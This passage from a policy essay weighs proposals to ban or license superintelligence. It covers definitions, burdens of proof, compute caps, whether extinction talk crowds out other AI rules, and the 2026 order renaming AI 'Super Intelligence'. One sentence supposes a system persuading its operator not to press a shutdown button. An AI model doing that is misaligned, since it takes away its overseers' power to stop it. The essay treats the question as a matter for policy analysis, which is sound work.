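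LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposes the broadest ban, which would make the "pursuit" of superintelligence illegal and set up a system to monitor companies and enforce the law. This would be easy to apply to a company that says it is pursuing superintelligence. Miotti quotes Sam Altman calling OpenAI a superintelligence research company "before anything else". But a company could stop mentioning superintelligence and continue the same research.

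*Whitman* supports passing a law with a broad purpose and having an agency fill in the details, but not sending anyone to prison before the agency has done so. *The problem with defining an AGI*, an essay on Substack, similarly argues that calls for a ban are useful because they widen the range of policies politicians will consider, but that if nobody defines the thresholds, the companies' lawyers will find loopholes.

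### Moving the burden of proof

Tegmark's answer to Ball put the burden of proof on the developer, as did the wording by Aguirre that Gary Marcus preferred. Tegmark gave the example of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. The Food and Drug Administration doesn't need a rule against drugs that stop limbs from growing, he said, because it makes companies run trials that measure side effects.

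He wrongly described a disaster among American babies on a huge scale, but the real history supports his argument better. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide because the manufacturer's evidence of safety was poor. One of her worries was nerve damage. When doctors later published the link with birth defects, the drug still wasn't on sale in the United States, so Kelsey's refusals had protected people from a harm that nobody had defined when she made them.

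Russell wants a numerical limit on the risk of extinction from AI. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell says people accept a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, and might accept a chance of extinction from AI of one in 100 million, about the same as from an asteroid. Some chief executives put the chance closer to one in ten. Their figure isn't yearly, but even spread over a century it would be about 100,000 times Russell's limit, if his limit is yearly. Tegmark gave the legal limit for a meltdown as one in 10,000 years, which is a hundred times laxer than the meltdown figure Russell gave. Someone would have to choose the limit for AI too, and the choice would be political.

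Ball objected that regulators don't usually ask anyone to prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't make a manufacturer prove that a plane won't crash, but asks for positive statements about its parts, such as what the turbine blades are made of. This is only partly right, because the agency's rules also require that any failure that would prevent a safe landing be "extremely improbable", which its guidance treats as about one in a billion per flight hour. So a regulator has turned a vague phrase into a number. But engineers can estimate the chance of such a failure from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and wires. An AI model has no such parts, and, as Scher and colleagues write, nobody can say with any certainty how it would act in situations unlike its training.

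The vagueness therefore moves into the word "safe". Aguirre tries to remove it by saying that a guarantee should include an estimated probability of failure and a reason to believe the estimate. Any company can supply an estimate. To justify it, he hopes for mathematical proof, which already works for short programs and simple properties. But a proof that a system will shut down when its operator presses a button wouldn't rule out the system persuading the operator not to press it.

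Shifting the burden of proof does change who loses when nobody knows the answer. Suppose experts can't agree whether a proposed model would be controllable. Under a criminal ban, prosecutors couldn't prove their case beyond reasonable doubt and the developer would go free, whereas under a permit system the developer would have to wait. For people who fear extinction, that delay is the purpose of requiring a permit. But the burden is heavy for a developer whose product is harmless, so it matters a great deal which developers have to carry it.

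### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre would place it on systems that combine three properties. He rejects "human level" as a dividing line, because people differ enormously at any given task and because, like Kevin Kelly, he expects AI's abilities to be uneven. He reads the initials AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence:

- Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction or oversight.
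- Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can handle and how well it adapts to new ones.
- Intelligence is how good it is at those tasks.

"Full" AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts. This is a higher standard than most people have in mind when they say AGI, because no individual could meet it. Superintelligence outperforms human experts collectively.

The definition is meant to be used in law. Developers of systems high in all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had been careful, and in some cases their executives could face criminal charges. Judges could also halt dangerous projects. Developers could escape the strictest rules by showing that one property was missing or reliably under control. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant might be general and autonomous but not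 very capable, and a system that only answers questions might be highly capable and general but not autonomous.

A test that requires autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence together handles doubtful cases better than a single threshold does. The makers of a program that predicts protein shapes don't need to know exactly where autonomy or superhuman intelligence begins, because their program is plainly narrow. Only systems near the boundary on all three counts remain in doubt.

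The exemption for passive systems looks the weakest. Aguirre notes that developers can turn a language model into an agent by wrapping other software around it, and that greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others. Miotti also accuses companies of making their systems as autonomous as possible. And some narrow, passive systems are dangerous. Aguirre would put an expert virology program under stricter rules, which amounts to a separate rule about biological weapons. He concedes that no current definition will get everyone to agree on when AGI exists, so he adds hard limits on computing power.

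### Leaving a margin for error

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when AI will become dangerous. In "Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they see no barrier in principle to a breakthrough tomorrow, but say that smarter-than-human AI might also be a decade away. A critic could take this uncertainty as a reason not to change the law until more is known.

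Nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues argue that the less a government knows about where the danger begins, the further below its best guess it should set the limit on training. They think a limit that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low. If the limit is too low, people go without some harmless systems until the government raises it, whereas a limit that is too high may lead to everyone's death before it can be lowered. Aguirre adds that the decision has to come before anyone builds such a system, because a finished one would have cost so much that its owners would be under enormous pressure to use it, and thieves would be tempted to steal it.

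This is a good reason to leave some margin, but it doesn't determine how much. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, which is less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Aguirre would start with a cap of 10^27, a thousand times higher. No model had used that much when he wrote in March 2025, but leading models have since roughly reached that level.

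The size of the margin depends on how much harm a mistaken ban would do. As a hypothetical example, if a halt removed all danger of extinction but delayed medical advances that would have prevented 1% of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, it would lead to 600,000 more deaths a year. If Ball's 0.01% is the chance that all eight billion people die, it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, so a halt would save more lives than it lost if it lasted less than about 16 months. At 10%, which Scher and colleagues say is the figure many experts give, the limit would be more than 1,300 years. Counting future generations would favour the halt still more. The case for a halt therefore depends almost entirely on the probability of disaster, and uncertainty about where the danger begins isn't evidence that there is any danger.

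Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty has other drawbacks. It would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also say that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology. Ball's worst fear is tyranny, and he thinks licensing would make it more likely. He argues that someone has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. Under a ban, only an approved group could do that, which would give the group a monopoly, perhaps a worldwide one.

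A mistaken ban might also last, because no one can discover that a system is harmless if it is never built. Ball criticized the FDA for this kind of rigidity. Its trials measure average results in large populations, which suits a disease that is much the same in everyone but not a treatment tailored to one patient's cancer. The people who run the trials also have an interest in keeping them. Governments can raise a limit that proves too low, but they may not do it quickly.

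### Waiting for a settled definition

The British government has so far preferred to wait. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, the government told the House of Lords in January 2026 that people were still debating how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it. It said its AI Security Institute would watch for signs of superintelligence in the meantime. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government declined in September to support Sobel's bill but said it was exploring narrower measures on national security.

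Laws take time. Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took effect about three and a half years after it was proposed. If Parliament took as long, it would have to start years before the danger arrived, when the concept would presumably still be unclear. Tegmark made the same point to Ball, warning that standards introduced in three to five years might come after superintelligence.

Miotti also argues that a government that waits for a perfect definition might be unable to enforce it. Today one company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one in the Netherlands builds the machines needed to make them, and the data centres are visible in satellite images. He thinks that within a few years better algorithms and chips could reduce the resources needed for superintelligence so much that nobody could monitor them.

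Ball replied that definitions of superintelligence improve as it gets closer. He borrowed Amodei's comparison to a long drive, where "Chicago" is a good enough destination when setting out, but the driver needs a neighbourhood, a street and a house number on reaching the outskirts. Ball thinks the concept in Bostrom's 2014 book is now too coarse. He also told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", although he thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years.

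Ball's reply is a good argument against writing today's guesses into a detailed statute, but a much weaker one against steps that would help under almost any definition, such as Aguirre's proposal that companies report how much computing power they use. Officials can rewrite a definition quickly if Congress or Parliament lets them, but they can't quickly find chips that nobody has kept track of. Still, urgency isn't enough by itself, because it would justify passing any bill, however bad. The case for acting early favours measures that a government can start soon and correct easily, rather than a permanent ban with 20-year prison terms.

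### Permanent bans, conditional bans and slower development

People who accept all these arguments still disagree about what to stop and for how long.

| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, and for a time other advanced AI development | Never for superintelligence; for the rest, once a regulator has rules |
| 2025 Statement | Superintelligence | With scientific consensus and public support |
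| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research leading towards superintelligence | When people can develop it safely, possibly after decades |
| Aguirre | Full AGI and superintelligence | When developers can guarantee control |
| Russell, in Koch | Release of any system without proof of safety | When its developer supplies the proof |

A permanent ban makes most sense to someone who thinks control is impossible. Miotti comes close to this when he calls an international prohibition "the only solution", but his reason is that no technical answer is in sight, which could change. Aguirre says that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact", but he allows that humanity might one day choose, after a global discussion, to build a controllable AGI or to let machines run the world. Few of the researchers seem to want the permanent ban in Sanders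 and Casar's bill. However, a ban that can be lifted once a condition is met gives companies a reason to spend money persuading people that they have met it.

The choice between a halt and a slowdown depends partly on how long it would take to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A researcher who thinks alignment needs two more years of work could be content with a halt in just those two countries. Scher and colleagues think alignment may need decades, so they want a worldwide halt that begins before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

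Aguirre also supports *A Narrow Path*, a stricter plan by Miotti and others that would move all frontier development into a single international body, but he thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan. Ball's objection about monopoly applies most strongly to *A Narrow Path*, since it would deliberately create one.

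## Whether talk of superintelligence has crowded out other AI rules

If the distraction argument is right, people who hear about the risk of extinction from AI should worry less about bias and fraud, or legislatures that take up catastrophic risk should do less about chatbots, deepfakes and automated firing. Researchers have tested the effect on the public in experiments. The evidence on legislatures consists mostly of lists of laws, which are harder to interpret.

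### What alarming headlines do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing similar across topics.

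Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk affected these ratings.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
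| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(A P value is the chance of an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing. The adjustment allows for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested, 69 in all.)

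The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not reliably make them less worried about immediate harms. The one result that suggests otherwise is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The third study, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check the first two, found a small rise instead. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a real fall of 0.42 is unlikely. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

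The study's design favors the optimistic conclusion more than it appears to, because the control group read nothing. On a real front page, an article about extinction might replace one about wrongful arrests, leaving readers less informed about wrongful arrests. Participants could also rate every risk as very worrying, while a committee has limited time to divide among them. Hoes stated the result carefully in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

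*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, treats the experiments as evidence that talk of superintelligence doesn't distract individuals, but leaves open how it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A survey of the public can't show which experts a committee invites, which bills its staff have time to draft or what lobbyists ask for. The experiments still matter indirectly, since politicians who ignored present harms would face voters who cared about them.

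Talk of extinction may not hold people's attention long enough to crowd anything out. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when people hear about nearer harms, such as job loss or damage to mental health.

### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

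Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, made an early attempt to look beyond opinion surveys. In late 2023 he examined policy, Google searches, the Twitter followings of researchers working on present harms, and grants to their organisations. He also drew a comparison with environmentalism.

Some groups that work on AI's current harms received more money after extinction became front-page news. In August 2023, a few months later, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. Timnit Gebru's DAIR Institute also received more per year than before. That November, ten American philanthropies promised over $200 million for work on current harms.

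But foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of these decisions may have begun before the alarm. The figures also can't show how much the groups would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. ChatGPT may have made every cause connected with AI easier to fund.

The search data have a similar problem. Grunewald estimated that when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates assume that nothing except general interest in AI drives both kinds of search at once. That is hard to believe, because a single newspaper investigation could prompt both. Copyright is also a poor measure, because most people who search for it aren't thinking about AI.

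Grunewald's main example on policy was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. It was a good example at the time, but President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. Grunewald thought that each piece of evidence was weak but that together they were moderately reassuring. He concluded that people would do better to argue about how large the risks are.

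### State laws in 2025 and 2026

The legislative record is now much longer, and most of it comes from the American states. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 99 state AI laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) counted 159 for 2025, whereas the Transparency Coalition (2025), which campaigns for AI safeguards, had found only 73 by late October. Presumably they define AI laws differently.

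These totals are weak evidence of how well people are protected from harm. *The State of State AI 2025* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) found that about 9% of the bills it tracked became law, and most of those dealt with government use of AI or state investment instead of placing duties on companies. The subjects of the laws are more informative. The comparison below draws on Brennen and colleagues' report and an update, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

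| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | Laws in California and New York | 14 laws by 1 July |
| Data centres | 37 laws, mostly extending tax breaks | 28 laws by 1 July, many adding restrictions |
| Broad rules against algorithmic discrimination | Dozens of bills, all of which failed | Colorado greatly narrowed its 2024 law |
| Safety of frontier models | Laws in California and New York | A law in Illinois |

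Chatbot laws, which mostly protect children and people at risk of self-harm, spread much faster than laws on catastrophic risk. Republicans controlled eight of the 14 states that passed them in the first half of 2026. States also passed at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI. Only Illinois joined California and New York in adopting a full frontier law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the core requirements of all three laws as substantially the same.

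California has done a great deal on both frontier models and other uses of AI. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed a law requiring companion chatbot companies to commission independent child safety audits and assess their risks every year. He also signed a four-year ban on chatbots in toys for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that at the end of the month he signed laws that bar employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone or using biometric data to predict a worker's emotional state, and that require written notice when AI causes mass layoffs. Audits and risk assessments are also common in proposals for frontier models, so work on one subject may have supplied tools for the other.

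A critic could cite Newsom's decisions the year before, when he signed California's frontier law but vetoed a bill to limit children's access to chatbots. However, he signed a separate chatbot law that autumn, and objected that the vetoed bill was so broad it might keep minors off chatbots altogether.

States passed 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, and the number of states passing any fell from 39 to 29. Frontier laws can't have displaced the others, because states passed fewer frontier laws too. Brennen suspects that federal pressure caused the decline. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but said that federal policy should not override state rules on child safety or data centres. States were very active on both subjects in 2026.

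All three states with frontier laws are among the five that National Law Review's *AI Legislation* (2026) calls the most active on AI generally. This is weaker evidence against crowding out than it seems, because a large, well-staffed legislature can handle more bills of every kind, while a small one that meets for two months might have to choose between a frontier law and other AI rules.

Congress has passed no law on catastrophic risk from AI, but it did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025. Since May 2026, the act has required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, treats the act as narrow legislation in its review *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) and notes that Congress had not agreed on any broader framework.

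### Why broad rules on discrimination collapsed

The best evidence that talk of superintelligence has crowded out other AI rules concerns algorithmic discrimination, one of the harms that critics of such talk care about most. Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in 2024. It would have required companies to manage the risk of discrimination when they used AI for important decisions, such as whom to hire. In May 2026, before the law took effect, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on notice and disclosure. Meanwhile, the number of states with frontier AI laws rose from zero to three between 2025 and 2026.

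Other AI rules seem to have lost ground for reasons other than talk of superintelligence. When Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law in 2024, he worried that it would hamper innovation, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The Justice Department later joined a federal lawsuit against the law, and a court paused its enforcement, according to Engine. Brennen and colleagues attribute part of the wider retreat from such rules to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. The administration has also opposed state laws on frontier AI.

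A subtler version of the distraction argument could still hold. Companies may accept a frontier law because it costs them less than a law about hiring or lending, and legislators may then feel they have dealt with AI. OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois frontier bill, after it opposed similar bills elsewhere, is consistent with this. But Illinois had already passed a law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment, which took effect in January 2026, and didn't give it up in exchange for the frontier bill. New York's senate passed a broad bill on algorithmic discrimination in June 2026, the year after the state passed its frontier law.

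A national frontier law could crowd out other rules more literally, by overriding state law. Brennen warns that federal legislation on frontier models would disrupt state rules if it came with strong preemption, the legal term for this, or a moratorium on state action. A parent who wanted chatbot protections could lose them through a bill about catastrophic risk. That now looks much less likely, because Democratic proposals generally let states go further than federal rules, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*

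### Summits, the British institute and the EU AI Act

Outside the United States, critics can point first to Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out. The organisers argued that existing national and international bodies could handle present harms better, which is reasonable only if those bodies do so.

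The emphasis on catastrophe did not last. France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. If concern about extinction had been displacing concern about fairness, fairness should have gained attention when the first concern declined, but much of that attention went to investment and national competition.

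That same month, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics could fairly say that a present harm had lost its place to larger dangers. But the new priorities included fraud and child sexual abuse as well as weapons and cyberattacks, so some present harms gained attention. The government gave national security and economic growth as its reasons for the change.

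Critics have a better example in the EU's AI Act, which covers both kinds of harm. The rules closest to superintelligence started on time, while many of those on discrimination faced a delay. The Act's first prohibitions, which include most uses of AI to infer emotions at work, took effect in February 2025. Duties for makers of general-purpose models began that August, and makers of the most capable models must also assess large-scale risks. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing some of them until as late as December 2027 and others until August 2028.

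The Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and it was also trying to reduce the burden of regulation on European business. Earlier that year, executives of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models. They did not get a pause on either at the time, and the model rules had the earlier starting date. Nothing in this sequence suggests that officials postponed the hiring rules because they were busy with superintelligence.

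### What voters asked for in November 2026

Voters in the US midterm elections had heard a great deal about both present harms and loss of control. Polls differ on how much AI influenced them, partly because pollsters asked different questions. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found only 1% named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest of any option. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both results could be right, because AI can be a major factor in someone's vote without being the main reason for it. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

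In those measures, the side opposing data centre development won 40 of 41 local contests. Its reasons had little to do with superintelligence, despite three years of warnings about extinction. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When asked to explain their views, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills. A further 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry in general.

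Campaign spending is better evidence on whether preventing catastrophe and addressing present harms are rival causes. Public First, a group supporting stricter regulation with money from Anthropic and other advocates of AI safety, spent over $63 million. It helped elect to the House, among others, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier law, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of the Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. So donors worried about catastrophe helped elect a leading legislator on present harms. This was one group in one election, and it may have wanted Rutinel mainly as an ally on frontier models, but donors would not have supported him if the two causes were simply competing for money.

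(Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, against at least 41 of 48 for Leading the Future, its pro-industry rival. The comparison says little about voters' views, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.)

Some politicians do want Congress to deal with superintelligence first. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari said after the elections that Congress's "top priority" must be to rein in frontier labs, pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Greg Casar, who sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence, instead spoke of protecting "jobs, freedom, and lives" from AI billionaires, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (2026).

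National Law Review expects the new Congress to take up frontier safety, developers' liability, children's online safety and data centres. It thinks measures with support in both parties, such as children's safety and controls on chip exports, have the best chance, because President Trump can veto bills and most need 60 votes in the Senate. Concerns about present harms might therefore be easier to turn into law than concerns about future ones. Prosecutors and regulators can also act without new laws. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

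### Data that would settle the question

Crowding out would mostly affect bills that never got a hearing, and lists of enacted laws omit those bills. A better study would count hearing hours, witnesses and staff time for each AI subject, in the same committees before and after they took up superintelligence. It would also need similar committees that never took up superintelligence for comparison, because ChatGPT increased interest in nearly everything about AI at about the same time.

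Colorado would be a good place to look for crowding out, because it generally limits each legislator to five bills a year. A member who uses one on frontier models has one fewer for anything else. If such members introduced fewer bills on discrimination or children's safety than comparable colleagues, the critics would have direct evidence. If they instead gave up bills on unrelated subjects, such as water or roads, the frontier-model bills would have displaced other legislation, but not protections for people harmed by AI.

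Researchers could also repeat Hoes and Gilardi's experiment with legislators and their staff. Some participants would read about extinction and others about something else, and then all would divide a fixed number of hearing days among AI subjects instead of rating each harm separately. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, so at least some officials will answer questions about AI. To study funding, the most useful records would be the applications that foundations rejected and the foundations' reasons, since published grants show only who succeeded.

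## How companies and governments have changed the meaning of the word

According to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to call AI "Super Intelligence", so a document that never mentions artificial intelligence may still be about it. Anyone searching recent federal records for hearings or rules on AI now has to use both names. By the time of the order, companies had been broadening the word's meaning for more than a year.

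### Superintelligence as a product

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024. They announced "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and investors valued the company at $32 billion the following spring, before it had sold anything. The founders seem to have used the word in roughly Bostrom's sense, to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain.

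In November 2025 Sutskever described something different to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that he meant a system that could learn to do any job in the economy, rather than one that already knew how, and compared it to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who doesn't know much yet. Such a system would not meet Bostrom's definition when first built. It might meet it later, if many copies each learned a different job and pooled what they had learned, so a regulator who tested it only at release could miss the change.

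Mark Zuckerberg used the word more loosely in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025, soon after Meta had set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. He promised everyone a superintelligence that would help them reach their goals, create things and be better friends, and he expected people to use it largely through glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He described who would have the system and what they would do with it, but not how capable it would be. A good assistant could do most of it without surpassing anybody. Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta's AI systems had slowly begun to improve themselves, so he may also have had the stronger sense in mind. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, clearly meant the stronger sense in late 2026. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes his warning that he found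 it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Meta has therefore used the word both for a personal assistant and for a system that people might be unable to control.

Microsoft's version departs furthest from Bostrom's. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would always work for people, within limits, and would tend to specialise in particular problems. His leading example was a Microsoft program that had solved about 85% of a set of difficult published medical cases, against about 20% for experienced doctors, who had to work without books or colleagues. But a program that only diagnoses illness, like a chess engine, is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Suleyman had a good reason for the restriction, because a specialised system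 with little autonomy should be much easier to control. Aguirre would exempt many such systems from his strictest rules for the same reason. But Microsoft has not confined itself to specialised systems. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company had its own frontier models, which are general by definition.

These uses would cause trouble for a ban that left the word undefined. A prosecutor could quote Microsoft's own publicity to argue that a harmless diagnostic program was a superintelligence. A developer with a dangerous general system could cite the same publicity as proof that the word covers ordinary helpful products.

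### Executive Order 14434

Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September 2026, hours after hosting nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that he had told the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which reprints the order in full, reports that the White House also hoped a new name would help because AI had become unpopular.

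The order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. The executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting". Agencies need not rewrite earlier regulations, contracts or grants. The order changes no statute, places no duties on private companies and carries no penalty, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

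The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever "artificial intelligence" means in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That section covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Trump's order of January 2025 on an AI action plan used the same section to define "artificial intelligence", as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* shows. A spam filter decides which messages to hide, so it probably counts as "artificial intelligence" under the January 2025 order and as "Super Intelligence" under the September 2026 order.

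This definition was meant to be temporary. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to send Trump draft legislation with a new federal definition. He also had to assess whether the new definition should replace the existing definition of AI, and to list the other statutes Congress would need to amend. The deadline fell on 28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Brit Hume Slaps Down Trump's SI Mandate*. No proposal had become public by 6 December, when Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the current one. Kratsios may have submitted one privately, because the order doesn't require anyone to publish it.

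Any proposed definition will have to deal with a conflict in the order. The definition is supposed to reflect the abilities described in the opening section, which praises "today's frontier systems" for amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking creativity. Amplifying human ingenuity is a poor test for a court because it also describes tools that are not AI, such as microscopes. The new term also has to replace "AI" everywhere, including where it refers to much less advanced software. If Congress replaced the existing definition with one that covered only frontier systems, laws that rely on the old definition might no longer apply to an ordinary program that sorts job applications. Arnold & Porter warn that either a broader or a narrower definition could change which products such laws cover.

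### Reactions and mixed usage

Governor Newsom of California responded the next day with his own order, under which state agencies will keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government uses. Congressman Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote in early December that the new Congress would not call AI "SI" either, except for a frontier language model "close to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu was trying to restore the word's old meaning, although "close to" might cover some models that companies already sell.

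Experts mostly disliked the name. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said developers have every interest in calling their products super, but "just marketing" is all it is. Simon Coghlan, who lectures on digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, said the term exaggerates what AI can do now. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that others called it more aspirational than accurate. Guy Zidkia, who heads the company mylo AI, was more favourable and told Giella that the name acknowledges where the industry is going. But he defined superintelligence as surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field, which is close to Bostrom's 1998 wording and differs from the order's definition.

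Executives were divided. Elon Musk announced that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, and Jeff Bezos said he preferred "SI" because "artificial" made him think of sweeteners, according to a Greek report, InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ χαρακτηρίζει «εχθρούς» όσους επιμένουν στον όρο «τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* (2026). Sam Altman ruled out renaming OpenAI but said the company already talked about superintelligence a lot.

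Federal agencies have mostly complied, though unevenly. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to secure the AI supply chain, calls it the department's main effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. MIT Technology Review had found similar lapses a month earlier, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026). The Pentagon used the old term to announce a project a day after the order, and the National Institutes of Health put up banners warning that visitors might see both terms.

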